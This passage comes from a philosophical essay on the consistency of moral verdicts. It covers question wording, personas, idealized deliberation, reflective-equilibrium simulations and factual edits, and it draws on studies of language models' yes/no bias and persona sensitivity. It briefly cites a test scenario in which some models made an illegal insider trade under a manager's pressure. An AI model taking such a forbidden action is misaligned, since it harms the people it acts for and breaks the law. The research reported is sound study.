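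Reversing a question by changing "approve" to "oppose" leaves out people who are undecided, since they can honestly say "no" to both. The two questions are even further from being opposites if the experimenter reverses the action instead. Someone who finds either choice acceptable can answer "no" to both "Would it be wrong to close the branch?" and "Would it be wrong not to close it?" Someone who believes that every option in some dilemmas is wrong could even answer "yes" to both.

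Changing the question from the first to the third person leaves the act, the agent and the consequences the same. If the mayor may close the branch, she may do so whoever asks. But someone who asks in the first person will have to act, may feel guilty and may want reassurance. An adviser could take this into account in deciding what to say to the mayor and still hold the same view of what she may do.

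People judge differently when they imagine acting themselves. Schwitzgebel and Cushman describe experiments by Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) in which professional philosophers judged differently as actors than as observers. The difference was about as large as among non-philosophers but in the opposite direction. If putting oneself in the actor's place revealed a reason that observers miss, one would expect both groups' judgments to shift in the same direction. Models' verdicts also change when a story about an everyday dispute is told from a different point of view.

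Rewording a question can change the task. In one psychological experiment, participants received money and could spend it to reduce the electric shocks another person would get. Zhang, Yu and Liu (2026), in *TPvG*, gave a text version of the experiment to 11 language models. The models kept £0.36 on average when asked once, "What would you choose to do?", and £7.28 when asked over a series of rounds, "How much do you choose to spend this trial?" The second version required the models to choose an amount repeatedly, so they may have had good reason to treat it differently.

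### Can the same facts move us differently?

The problem of wording goes beyond the opening question, because an idealization procedure has to put everything it tells a person into some form. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive what he named *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant available information to mind, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. J. David Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, objects that the same facts can be represented in many ways, with different effects on what we want.

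The argument has four steps:

1. A person can respond to a fact only through some representation of it, such as a sentence, a picture or a graph.
2. The same facts have many accurate representations.
3. Some of these representations would lead her to different desires.
4. Nothing in the idea of full information tells us which representation to use.

Full information therefore does not determine a single set of desires. Suppose the resident learns about the families from a line in a report, "40 households without accommodation", and about the library from a film of children doing their homework there. She may want to keep the library open. If she instead sees a film of the families in their cars and reads a line about "homework use, weekday afternoons", she may want to close it. She learns of the same need and benefit both times. Unlike the problem of living several lives in sequence, this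 problem arises even if she considers all the facts at once.

Brandt's theory suggests a reply. He asks for ideal vividness, which rules out giving one side a film and the other a line in a report. He also excludes evaluative language, so nobody may describe the closure as callous. These rules remove the crudest differences, but they probably still allow more than one representation of each fact. A film can follow one child or show forty cars in a row, and it isn't clear which is more vivid. The words "saved" and "die" are not evaluative in the way "callous" is, yet switching between them reversed the majority choice in the disease problem.

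A defender could instead deny the second step by arguing that representations with different effects usually carry different information. The film of the cars shows frost on the windows and a girl wearing her coat to bed, which the report leaves out. A report that included these details might move the resident as much as the film does. This is a good reply for pictures, but it works for the disease problem only if something like Mandel's reading explains the whole effect.

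The procedure could instead show the resident many representations and let her compare them. Once she recognises that "200 saved" and "400 dead" describe the same outcome, she can ask herself what she thinks of that outcome. In that case the third step might hold for first reactions but fail for considered ones. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results are only mildly encouraging. The answers of participants who saw both wordings moved closer together but did not converge, and the second wording appeared in a different story, so participants never compared two descriptions of one case. Nobody can look at every representation, and the resident will see hers in some order.

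A rule to ignore biased reactions would bring back the earlier problem of who decides which factors are irrelevant. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* makes a similar point about language models, arguing that because some cognitive biases are useful, choosing which ones a model should have is itself an ethical decision. A resident moved more by one child's face than by a statistic about forty families may be making an error, or she may be responding properly to a person for the first time.

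The most modest reply is to accept Velleman's conclusion. The choice of representation, like the choice among idealization procedures, makes no difference if the resident would favour closing under every representation, and experiments on wording can help show how often that happens.

### Models that answer "no" to both questions

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on realistic moral dilemmas. Unlike people, most models leaned towards answering "no" whatever the question, so their decisions could flip when the researchers reversed it.

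One study included posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. One version of the question asked about doing something, and the other asked about not doing it. According to the news site 404 Media, the average gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

A person may be blameless whatever she does, so a model that answers "no" to both of these questions could be lenient rather than inconsistent. People who read the same posts rarely showed such a gap, which makes leniency a less likely explanation, but a model may still find both choices acceptable more often than people do.

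In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang investigated what makes a model favour one answer. A "no" combines a verdict (rejecting what the question proposes), a word, and a position on the page. Reversing the question alone cannot show which of these matters. Huang therefore varied the three separately and collected 1.35 million answers from ten recent models to 20 established dilemmas.

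The basic calculation is simple. Let *p*₊ be the share of runs that favour closing the branch when the question is "Do you approve?", and *p*₋ the share that favour it when the question is "Do you oppose?", so that a "no" to the second question counts as favouring closure. Then

*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 and *b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋,

where *z* estimates the model's stance and *b* its bias, both on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a model says "yes" to the first question in 40 runs out of 100 and "no" to the second in 80. An experimenter who asked only the first would report a majority against closing, and one who asked only the second would report a large majority for it. Here *z* is 0.2, which is a mild preference for closing, and *b* is −0.4, which is a strong pull towards the word "no".

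Huang also printed the two answers in the opposite order to separate the effect of the word from that of its position, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B to separate the word from the verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without extra reasoning, had a bias of −0.91, so it said "no" to nearly everything. About −0.70 of this came from the word and −0.21 from its position, though the exact figures are less certain because some of this model's answers were unusable. With neutral labels, it had no detectable preference for rejecting what the question proposed. That counts against the explanation that it was honestly undecided, because an undecided model should have rejected both proposals under any labels.

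GPT-5.6 Luna showed the opposite problem: it seemed consistent in the ordinary yes/no test, where its bias was −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. With neutral labels, however, it leaned strongly towards whatever the question proposed (+0.42). In the ordinary test, a bias against the word "yes" probably cancelled its tendency to agree. An experimenter who only reversed the question would have rated Luna among the most reliable models.

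The bias was largest on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided and disappeared where it had a clear view. Extra reasoning reduced some kinds of bias but did not remove them all. It lowered Sonnet 4.5's overall figure by 0.70 and Luna's tendency to agree from 0.42 to 0.22.

Huang then let models state their decisions in their own words instead of choosing from fixed answers, and had two other models independently classify each response. About 97.5 per cent of the responses committed to a course of action, and the classifiers agreed on 99.3 per cent of those they both scored. The resulting stances correlated well with the models' ratings of the same options (median 0.87). Free text therefore works well for reducing distortions caused by the answer format, but it doesn't address those caused by the wording of the question or the story, which Huang kept fixed.

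### Which rewordings move models most?

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) tested changes to the instructions around a dilemma. They used scenarios from the Moral Machine, an experiment in which a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill one of two groups. The model picks the better case. They changed the marks that separate parts of the prompt, turned an instruction into a question, and replaced "better for autonomous driving" with "better for you".

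In Oh and Demberg's largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, each change of punctuation altered about 11 per cent of the answers, and "better for you" altered 14 per cent. Some of these answers must have changed by chance, because the model chose its words partly at random. The researchers did not report how often two runs of the original prompt disagreed. The results are more informative for pairs of cases that differed in only one respect. The study had about 1,000 pairs of each kind and counted an answer as stable only if it was the same in the original prompt and in two versions of the changed prompt, which labelled the options differently.

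| Change to the prompt | More or fewer people | People or pets | Men or women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double bars between sections | 10 per cent | 5 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Triple hash signs between sections | 10 per cent | 7 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Instruction turned into a question | 12 per cent | 4 per cent | 70 per cent |
| "Better for you" | 21 per cent | 31 per cent | 68 per cent |

The figures are the share of answers that changed. If the model had chosen at random each time, the three answers would have failed to match in 75 per cent of pairs, so its choices between men and women were close to random. It preferred people to pets fairly consistently, and changes of punctuation hardly affected those answers, but the word "you" altered nearly a third of them. Perhaps the model took "Which case is better for you?" as a question about its own interests, or about what someone in its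 position would like. Someone could answer that question differently from one about good driving without being inconsistent, so this rewording should not count as a pure test of invariance.

When the car could swerve without harming anyone, the same model chose correctly 97 to 100 per cent of the time under every change, as long as the options kept their original labels. Like Huang's results, this suggests that wording mainly affects close cases. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models.

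The widest comparison of rewordings is in an appendix to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, where Libert and colleagues made nine classes of changes to the insider-trading scenario. Seven changed one kind of feature each, and the other two combined several. They measured the effect of each class with Cramér's *V*, which is 0 if every variant gives the same verdict rate and 1 if the variant completely determines the verdict.

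| What changed | Cramér's V |
|---|---|
| The stock and its ticker symbol, the tool names, the AI system's name, or the manager's name | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| The company's name, or the formatting | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| Wording and sentence structure, alone, with the tool names, or with everything else | Above 0.53 |

For two equally common variants whose verdict rates average 50 per cent, a V of 0.14 corresponds to rates of 43 and 57 per cent, and a V of 0.54 to rates of 23 and 77 per cent. So new wording moved verdicts far more than a new manager or stock. These V values are averages over the four models that sometimes made the illegal trade, and the models differed. Changes to the tool names were among the most disruptive for Mistral Small 3.2, and Llama 3.3 was the model mentioned earlier that never made the trade under certain company names.

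The ranking does not show that wording matters more than names when the same amount of text changes. Libert and colleagues note that the effect tended to grow with the amount of text they changed, and a new ticker symbol changes far less text than a rewritten conversation. A rewrite is also more likely to alter something a careful reader would notice. New phrasing could make the manager's messages in the scenario sound more desperate or more relaxed about the rules without changing any stated fact. The same doubt applies to the full paraphrases in their main experiment, which moved verdict rates by up to 99 points. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could rewrite one sentence at a time, keep its length the same, and ask readers who see only one version how much pressure the manager is applying.

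## Should the deliberator's starting persona and assumptions matter?

A new persona changes the deliberator rather than the wording of the library question. For example, a persona might read, "You are a nurse who cares most about people in need, and you believe that the bus to the other library has stopped running." This gives the deliberator *starting values* (a priority for need), a *background belief* about the bus, which is true or false whatever anyone values, and a *role*, which may bring duties with it. An experimenter who changes all three at once and measures how far the verdict moves can't tell whether it should have moved.

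| What the persona changes | Example | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | She puts need above promises | Philosophers disagree |
| Background beliefs | She thinks the bus has stopped running | Only until she learns the truth |
| Assigned role | "You are a nurse" | Only if the role affects what the question asks about |

### Whose values should the endpoint reflect?

Railton held that what is good for a person is what she would want herself to want after idealization. If so, the endpoint of deliberation should depend on the person it starts from. A procedure that brought a utilitarian and a defender of promises to the same conclusion about their own good would look suspicious, because it might have replaced one person's values instead of developing them.

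Michael Smith defends a different view in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He holds that we have reason to do what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. He also thinks that when we talk about reasons, we assume that all fully rational people would want the same thing done in the same circumstances. On this view, if two residents reflect and still disagree about the library, at least one of them has missed a fact, reasoned badly or stopped too soon.

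The two views can have the same implications for many personal choices. Smith allows a person's tastes to count among her circumstances, so all fully rational people could agree that someone who loves reading has a reason to live near a library and that someone who hates it does not. But the library question is about what a city may do, and the residents disagree even though the city's circumstances are the same for all of them.

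Letting the endpoint depend on the person is a problem when someone's values are coherent and terrible. A resident might want above all to keep poor families out of her neighbourhood. She knows every relevant fact, never contradicts herself, and concludes that the branch must stay open so that the shelter never opens. The philosopher Sharon Street calls people like this "ideally coherent eccentrics". A defender can reply that the procedure isn't meant to tell the council what to do, but the procedure still implies that spite can be good for her.

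Smith would say that the spiteful resident has reasoned badly, but it is hard to say where, because her spite seems to involve no factual mistake or inconsistency. He answers that deliberation involves removing errors and also looking for a set of desires that one can justify as a system, and that this search can create new desires and destroy old ones. Yet the resident's desires may already form a neat system. Counting concern for others as part of being rational would put the moral conclusion into the definition of rationality. Smith accepts that if fully rational people would not converge, there are no reasons of the kind he describes. He draws some hope from past moral disputes that argument helped to settle, such as the one over slavery.

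His view is also hard to test, because a defender can blame any disagreement on incomplete reflection. But it does suggest that people's endpoints should move closer together as they learn more and reason better. A gap that stayed the same however much they improved would count against his view.

### Can the actual person choose her ideal self?

Even one person's starting values may lead to several endpoints. Suppose a resident loves books, children and justice. With full information and no contradictions, she might become a teacher who campaigns for libraries, a volunteer who runs shelters, or a zealot who occupies council buildings. Each of these ideal selves develops values she already has, but they would give her different advice about the branch.

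She could follow the ideal self most like her present self. But idealization was supposed to correct her present self's mistakes, so it is unclear why that similarity should be a reason to follow it. She could instead let the ideal selves vote, as in the parliament that crazy88 and the co-author describe. With a suitable voting rule, this might always produce an answer, but she would rarely be able to work out what it was. She might also see little reason to follow it, since the selves who voted for it may have had incompatible reasons.

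Another proposal lets the actual person choose among her possible ideal selves. She should do what her preferred one would want her to do, meaning the one she would pick if she could survey them all. That self acts as a trustee, who pursues her interests as it judges best and doesn't simply carry out her present wishes.

Critics may object that this leaves the final choice to the person whose ignorance and inconsistency made idealization necessary. The reply is that she chooses only among selves who have full information and coherent values, so she can't pick a bad one by the standards of idealization. Also, if she commits to the teacher's life and later acts on the volunteer's original advice, she is following an outdated ideal self, because her current ideal selves take account of her commitment and what she would lose by abandoning it.

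The proposal yields a single answer only if she would make the same choice however she surveyed the candidates, and the experiments on order and wording give reason to doubt that she would. She chooses as she is now, before any idealization, and she might pick the teacher if she meets the teacher first and the volunteer if she meets the volunteer first. The spiteful resident could also choose a spiteful ideal self, so although the proposal helps when there are too many endpoints, it doesn't rule out terrible ones.

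### Simulated people with different starting points

Computer simulations can show how much difference starting commitments make when everyone follows the same method. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned reflective equilibrium into a program. A simulated person has *commitments*, the sentences she accepts, and a *theory*, a set of principles meant to account for them. A fixed network of arguments determines which sentences imply which. The program scores each combination of commitments and theory as

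*Z* = *α*₁ × account + *α*₂ × systematicity + *α*₃ × faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to 1. Account measures how closely the theory's implications match the commitments. Systematicity is high when a few principles imply a lot. Faithfulness falls when the person drops or contradicts commitments she started with. She picks the best theory for her commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

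Their main example has two principles and five other sentences, which we can treat as judgments about cases. Principle 1 implies judgments 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 6. Principle 2 implies judgments 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. The sentences have no content, but one could read the principles as "need comes first" and "promises come first".

| Starting commitments | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| Judgments 3, 4 and 5 | Principle 1 |
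| Judgments 3, 4 and 5, and principle 2 | Principle 1, with principle 2 given up |
| Judgments 3, 4, 5 and 7, and the denial of 6 | Principle 1, with judgment 7 given up |
| Judgments 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 | Principle 1 or principle 2, depending on a random choice |

Three different starting points lead to the same endpoint, and one person ends up rejecting a principle she started with. Someone who starts with all five judgments has equal support for both principles, so changing the seed can change her endpoint.

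Freivogel (2023) used the same model in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* to test starting points. He generated 13,000 random networks of seven sentences and their negations, and ran the program from two random sets of starting commitments for each network. He counted only endpoints in *full equilibrium*, where the score is as high as possible and the theory implies all of the person's commitments and nothing else. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one such endpoint.

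In 77 per cent of those cases (10,440), the person had only one possible endpoint, however the program broke ties. In 2,444 networks, both starting points had exactly one endpoint, and the two endpoints were the same in 27 per cent of these networks (648). Beisbart and colleagues suggest treating background theories as part of the network of arguments. On that reading, Freivogel's pairs shared all their background beliefs and differed only in their starting commitments, yet most of them reached different endpoints.

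Freivogel also measured weaker forms of agreement. Two sets of commitments are *compatible* if someone could accept both without contradiction. Only 7 per cent of the starting pairs were compatible, compared with 31 per cent of the pairs of endpoints. Some of this increase comes from people resolving contradictions in their own views, because a set that contradicts itself is incompatible with every other set. Average sentence-by-sentence similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose less, from 0.46 to 0.57.

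He then took 30 networks and, in each, tried all 2,186 sets of starting commitments that did not include both a sentence and its negation. In the median network, 870 of these sets reached full equilibrium, at only 22 different endpoints. But in every network, each of the seven sentences was accepted at some endpoint and rejected at another. This is a mixed result for Smith. Reflection rules out most combinations of views and brings the model's deliberators closer together, but someone with unusual enough starting commitments can still end up defending any given sentence.

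How close they get depends on the weights, as Freivogel's checks with other settings show.

| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | Pairs with the same endpoint | Compatible pairs of endpoints | Median number of endpoints per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34 per cent | 57 per cent | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 (main setting) | 27 per cent | 31 per cent | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 31 per cent | 31 per cent | 32 |
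| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 24 per cent | 30 per cent | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15 per cent | 23 per cent | 55 |

Agreement was lowest when faithfulness had the most weight. Someone who thinks the endpoint should be the person's own has a reason to weight faithfulness, because it helps make the endpoint hers. Someone who expects all rational people to agree may see no reason to give starting commitments any weight, a setting that Freivogel's checks do not include. The simulations can't decide between these two views, because the programmer has to take a position on part of the dispute before running them.

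A rival simulation suggests that people can diverge even from the same starting point. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, gave ten simulated people a series of cases to accept or reject. Each person's principle was a central case and a limit on how far other cases could differ from it. If her intuition about a new case conflicted with the principle, she could suppress the intuition, move the central case, change the limit or postpone the decision. The rules guaranteed that each person would reach an equilibrium, but the ten rarely reached the same one. Giving them the same starting principle, intuitions or way of handling conflicts made agreement more likely, but small choices along the way could still lead them to different principles. Neither simulation let people talk to each other, which might have increased or reduced agreement.

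### When better information removes a difference

Suppose two residents both want to help as many people as possible. One would close the library branch because she believes children can take the bus to the other library, and her neighbour would keep it open because he believes the bus has stopped running. Their disagreement should disappear once they know the timetable. Idealization is supposed to supply such information, so if an endpoint still depends on a false belief about the bus, the procedure has failed.

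A comment under the post by crazy88 and the co-author describes how a machine might make this correction. The machine would model how a person makes decisions, separate her basic values from her beliefs about the world, replace those beliefs with its own more accurate ones and run the decision again. An experimenter can do something similar by giving every persona the correct facts during the run and checking whether verdicts that initially differed converge.

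This works best for facts that someone can look up. Often a deliberator has only evidence, and by Bayes' rule her new odds for a claim are her old odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Suppose one resident is 90 per cent sure that the bus will still be running in five years, her neighbour thinks it only 10 per cent likely, and a transport report provides three-to-one evidence that it will. She moves to 96 per cent and he moves to 25, so they may still disagree about the branch. Thousand-to-one evidence would take them both above 99 per cent. Starting beliefs thus matter less as evidence gets stronger, but evidence about some morally important questions, such as how a broken promise affects long-term trust in the council, may never be that strong.

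It may also be impossible to replace a person's beliefs without disturbing her values. Suppose a resident cares about promises because her parents taught her that God punishes people who break them, and she later stops believing this. She might then stop caring about promises, or she might value them for their own sake. The machine would have to decide which outcome counts as *her* view, and correct information about the world might not be enough to decide. The comment concedes that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy.

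Other disagreements only look factual. Two residents can know everything the council said and did and still dispute whether the council broke its promise by closing the branch after a sudden rise in homelessness. If Sobel is right that people can judge some lives only by living them, a single deliberator may be unable to use all the relevant information at once.

### When "you are a nurse" is a reason

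A role sometimes changes what a person ought to do. Suppose the question is "A patient's brother has asked me what is wrong with her. May I tell him?" A nurse has a duty of confidentiality that a neighbour who heard the news from the patient may not have, so the verdict should depend on whether the person asking is a nurse. It should also depend on the role when the role brings abilities or powers relevant to the act, such as being able to give first aid.

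In the library case, a nurse, a plumber and a bus driver would all be judging what the city may do. Their jobs don't change the city's duties, so their roles alone should make no difference. "You are the mayor who made the promise" is different if the question becomes "May I close the branch?", because closing it would break the deliberator's own promise.

Even where a role should make no difference, it may bring in values and beliefs that do. A model told that it is a nurse may infer that it should care more about vulnerable people, or recall how living in a car through the winter affects a child's health. An experimenter can separate the effect of the job title from the effect of these values and beliefs by stating the same values and medical facts for every role. If the verdict on the library still varies with the job title, the model has failed a test of invariance.

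An instruction to play a role can also change the task. A model asked what a typical nurse would say is predicting other people's opinions, so it ought to answer differently when asked about a typical soldier. But a model asked to use a nurse's knowledge to work out what the city may do should keep its own moral standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as starting from judgments the deliberator actually holds. The views of a newly assigned persona don't clearly meet that condition. Runs with personas may show where other people's values would lead, but they are poor evidence of what the model itself would value after reflection.

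### How far personas move models' moral answers

Experiments with language models confirm that personas have large effects, though most of them mix values, beliefs and roles. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, told 15 models to play each of 100 characters and answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. This psychological survey has 30 questions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. People rate from 0 to 5 how relevant considerations are to right and wrong, and how much they agree with moral statements. Each character answered each question ten times.

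Costa and colleagues found that repeated ratings by the same character had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 0.3 points in the least consistent models and 0.01 in the most consistent, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The characters' average ratings had a standard deviation of 0.66 to 1.04 points, depending on the model. Changing the character therefore moved ratings at least twice as much as chance did in every model. The researchers used a temperature of 0.1. The gap would be narrower at ordinary, higher temperatures, which make repeated answers much more variable but have a smaller effect on the differences between characters.

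A model's consistency in repeated runs was almost unrelated to how far a new character would move it (the correlation across models was −0.03). The models from Anthropic were by far the most consistent, and which company made a model explained nearly all the differences in consistency. Costa and colleagues conclude that consistency depends mainly on the later stages of training, in which companies shape a model's behaviour. They found no clear effect of company on how far characters moved a model, and they attribute this kind of change to the earlier stage, in which models learn from large amounts of text. The evidence for this second conclusion is weaker, because the study could easily have missed a real effect of company. Company explained 54 per cent of the differences in how far characters moved the models, but about 36 per cent would be expected by chance with 15 models from six companies.

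These shifts are not a fault in themselves, since the researchers asked for role-play and a model playing a strict traditionalist ought to rate authority more highly than one playing a rebel. The questionnaire records immediate ratings, so the results show that a persona can set a model's starting values. They don't show whether models with different personas would still reach different conclusions after reflection.

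Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, came closer to testing deliberation. They made 500 personas by randomly combining age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Four models then used these personas to judge 131 everyday relationship disputes that people had disagreed about. Ratings ran from 1 (blaming the person telling the story) to 5 (blaming the others involved), and the average human rating was 3.

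GPT-4o tended to blame the storyteller, averaging 2.86 without a persona and below 3 for every group of personas. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick also tended to blame the storyteller whatever the persona, but Qwen3-235B did not. Personas mainly affected how much blame the storyteller got. Ideology and personality had the strongest effects, and authoritarian-right personas blamed the storyteller most and libertarian-left personas least. Social class had no significant effect.

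An ideology comes with values, so changing a persona's ideology should be expected to shift blame. Nationality is harder to classify. French personas blamed the storyteller less than Chinese ones did, even though the researchers had assigned ideologies and personalities regardless of nationality. The models seem to have added values or customs that they associate with each country. This may help predict what an average French person would say, but a procedure meant to idealize one particular French resident should start from her own values and not adjust them for her nationality.

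Liu and colleagues then paired personas that disagreed and let them argue for up to five rounds. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones, and so did personas with high openness, agreeableness or conscientiousness. When debates ended in agreement, personas with low openness or agreeableness were more likely to have kept their original answer. But calling a persona agreeable comes close to instructing it to give way, so its change of mind is weak evidence that the other side had better reasons. This also makes it harder to read the higher agreement rates, as someone who shares Smith's view might, as a sign that argument brings open-minded people together.

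None of the six traits was an occupation, so the experiment does not show how models respond to a bare role such as "you are a nurse" when the stated values and facts stay the same.

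## Should a small change in the facts change the outcome?

Unlike a new persona, which changes the deliberator, a new fact changes the case she is judging. Her verdicts on different cases must respect *universalizability*, the principle that cases alike in every morally relevant respect get the same verdict. For example, if the council may close this branch, a council elsewhere with the same need, promise and bus may close its branch too.

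The philosopher R. M. Hare defended a strong form of universalizability, a principle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) traces back to Kant. A weaker principle, *supervenience*, requires only that every moral difference comes with some non-moral difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* states it as the claim that worlds with the same natural properties have the same moral properties. Suppose a resident accepts the closure in Leeds but condemns it in Hull, and the only difference she can find is the name of the city. Her judgments satisfy supervenience, because the two cases differ, but they violate universalizability unless a city's name is a reason to judge the cases differently.

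Both principles forbid a new verdict when no fact has changed, but neither requires a new verdict whenever a fact changes. One city may have forty families in need and another sixty, and both may be free to close a branch. Universalizability also doesn't settle which facts are relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of someone whose principle is not to lie to friends. He can lie to strangers without inconsistency, although we may object that his principle is partial. An experimenter who edits the facts therefore has to decide what sort of edit she is making before she can say whether the verdict should change.

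### Four kinds of factual edit

| Kind of edit | Library example | What the verdict should do |
|---|---|---|
| Inert detail | The branch has a green door, not a red one | Stay the same |
| Step along one scale | Thirty-nine families need the shelter, not forty | Stay the same or move towards keeping the branch, without turning back as the number falls further |
| Step across a threshold | The number falls to the point where the promise outweighs the need | It may flip |
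| New reason | A bequest requires that the building stay a library | Move the way the reason points, and flip if the reason is decisive |

You can't tell from an edit's wording which row it belongs in. Going from forty families to thirty-nine is usually a step along a scale, but it may cross a threshold. Some thresholds come from the deliberator's own weighing of the reasons. On the simplest account, which Keeling sets out and then criticises in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, each reason has a weight, and an act is permissible only if the weights in its favour add up to more than the weights against it. Suppose each family counts 1 towards closing, while the promise counts 25 against it and the children's homework 14.5. Closing then wins by half a point with forty families and loses by half a point with thirty-nine.

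Other thresholds come from the circumstances of the case. A charity might pay for the shelter only if it houses at least forty families. Changing the number from forty to thirty-nine would then leave all of them without shelter, so the edit removes most of the case for closing. An experimenter who classed this edit as slight would wrongly mark down a deliberator for reversing her verdict.

The rule against turning back applies only if everything except the number stays fixed, including whether closing the branch would solve the problem. The council could put one family in a spare flat, so it would have no reason to close the branch. With forty families it might need the building. The building would be far too small for four hundred, so the council would have to find another site and could keep the branch open. "Keep, close, keep" is therefore a sensible series of verdicts here.

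### A long series of tiny steps

Many people find it hard to accept that one extra family can flip a firm verdict, as it must somewhere between none and forty, and their reluctance leads to an old puzzle that philosophers call the *sorites*, from the Greek for "heap":

1. The city may close the branch to shelter forty families.
2. For any number of families, if the city may close the branch for that many, it may also close it for one fewer.
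3. So the city may close the branch for no families at all.

Applying the second premise forty times leads to an absurd conclusion, even though each step looks plausible because one family more or less rarely seems enough to make a wrong act right. An experimenter who requires that a slight change in the facts never alter the verdict is using that premise as her test, and only a deliberator who gives the same answer for every number could pass it.

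Forty small changes in the number of families add up to a large change in the reasons bearing on the verdict, but changing the seed a thousand times doesn't change those reasons at all. An experimenter can therefore require the same distribution of verdicts across a whole series of seeds.

One response to the puzzle is to accept an exact cut-off, like the one in the sum with weights of 1, 25 and 14.5. Critics find it incredible that there is such a sharp moral difference between thirty-nine families and forty. The philosopher John Broome, whom Keeling quotes, doubts that a reason's weight is as precise as a number. If weights are only rough, there may be a band, perhaps from thirty families to forty-five, in which the reasons don't determine the answer. This helps with the middle of the series, but critics can ask why the band starts at thirty rather than twenty-nine.

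An experimenter can design a fair test without solving the puzzle. She can allow the verdict to flip once, anywhere in a plausible range, and count a flip back as a failure. She should also start a fresh run for each number. Within a single run, one verdict can commit the deliberator to the next, as with the boxcar cases, so the verdict may flip at a different number when the numbers go up than when they go down.

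### When one fact changes what another counts for

Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by changing it alone and keeping everything else fixed. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, describes the most famous example, which James Rachels published in 1975. In one case, a man drowns his innocent cousin. In the other, a man sets out to drown his cousin, finds him already drowning, and stands by. Rachels thought neither man behaves worse than the other, and concluded that the bare difference between killing and letting die does not matter in other cases either, such as euthanasia.

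Frances Kamm disputes his verdict on the two men. She thinks that if killing one of them would bring the child back to life, it would be permissible to kill the man who drowned him but not the man who stood by, so the two differ morally. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacked the inference itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he argued that it assumes that a factor which matters anywhere makes a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. This assumption is natural if reasons add up like weights on a scale, where removing a weight always changes the total, but it fails if reasons interact.

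The library case can include such an interaction. Suppose children can reach the other library by bus or by a footpath. If an experimenter removes only one of these routes, the verdict rightly stays the same, because the children can use the other. Testing one fact at a time, she would conclude that neither route matters. But if she removes both, the children can't reach any library, and the verdict may have to change.

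Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of *moral particularism*, goes further. Particularists deny that moral judgment depends on principles, largely because they accept *holism*, the view that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason on the other side. A standard example is about belief. If something looks red to you, you normally have a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue.

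Holists have names for the facts that change what another fact counts for, and each has a counterpart in the library case:

- A *defeater* cancels a reason. If the neighbourhood has released the council from its promise, the promise may no longer count against closing.
- An *enabler* lets something count as a reason. The families' need favours closing this branch only if people could live in the building.
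- An *intensifier* strengthens a reason, as a freezing winter strengthens the case for a shelter.
- An *attenuator* weakens one, as an evening homework club at the school would weaken the case for the library.

An edit can therefore have opposite effects in different cases. Keeling discusses John Horty's example of someone deciding whether to go for a run. Heat and rain are each a reason to stay at home, but rain makes heat easier to bear, so in a simplified version she should run if it is both hot and raining or neither. Let *w*₁ be the weight of heat and *w*₂ the weight of rain, and let each count positively when present and negatively when absent. Then the weights have to satisfy

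*w*₁ + *w*₂ ≥ 0 (hot and raining, so run),
*w*₁ − *w*₂ < 0 (only hot, so stay),
−*w*₁ + *w*₂ < 0 (only raining, so stay).

Adding the last two lines gives 0 < 0, so no weights work. An experimenter who added rain only on cool days would conclude that rain counts against running, and would then mark a deliberator down for responding correctly on a hot day.

Defenders of the view that reasons add up reply that the example misdescribes the reasons. Discomfort always counts against running, and heat and rain matter only because they affect it. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, makes a similar reply to Dancy. He thinks Dancy's examples concern reasons that aren't ultimate, and he finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. This may rescue the theory that ultimate reasons add up, but it helps experimenters less, because the details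 they change, such as buses and footpaths, aren't ultimate reasons.

If the interactions followed no pattern, holism would make her task hopeless, because she could infer nothing from a deliberator's response to one case about the right response to the next. Generalists, who think that morality depends on principles, answer that context can matter in regular ways. For example, the principle "A promise counts unless the person who received it releases you" allows the same promise to matter in one case and not in another. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any principles that happened to fit would be "cosmic accidents". Universalizability is compatible with either view, because it compares whole cases, including their defeaters and enablers. Dancy rejects a further claim he read into Hare, that a reason in one case must be a reason in every case where it occurs, and on the same side. Other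 philosophers dispute his reading of Hare.

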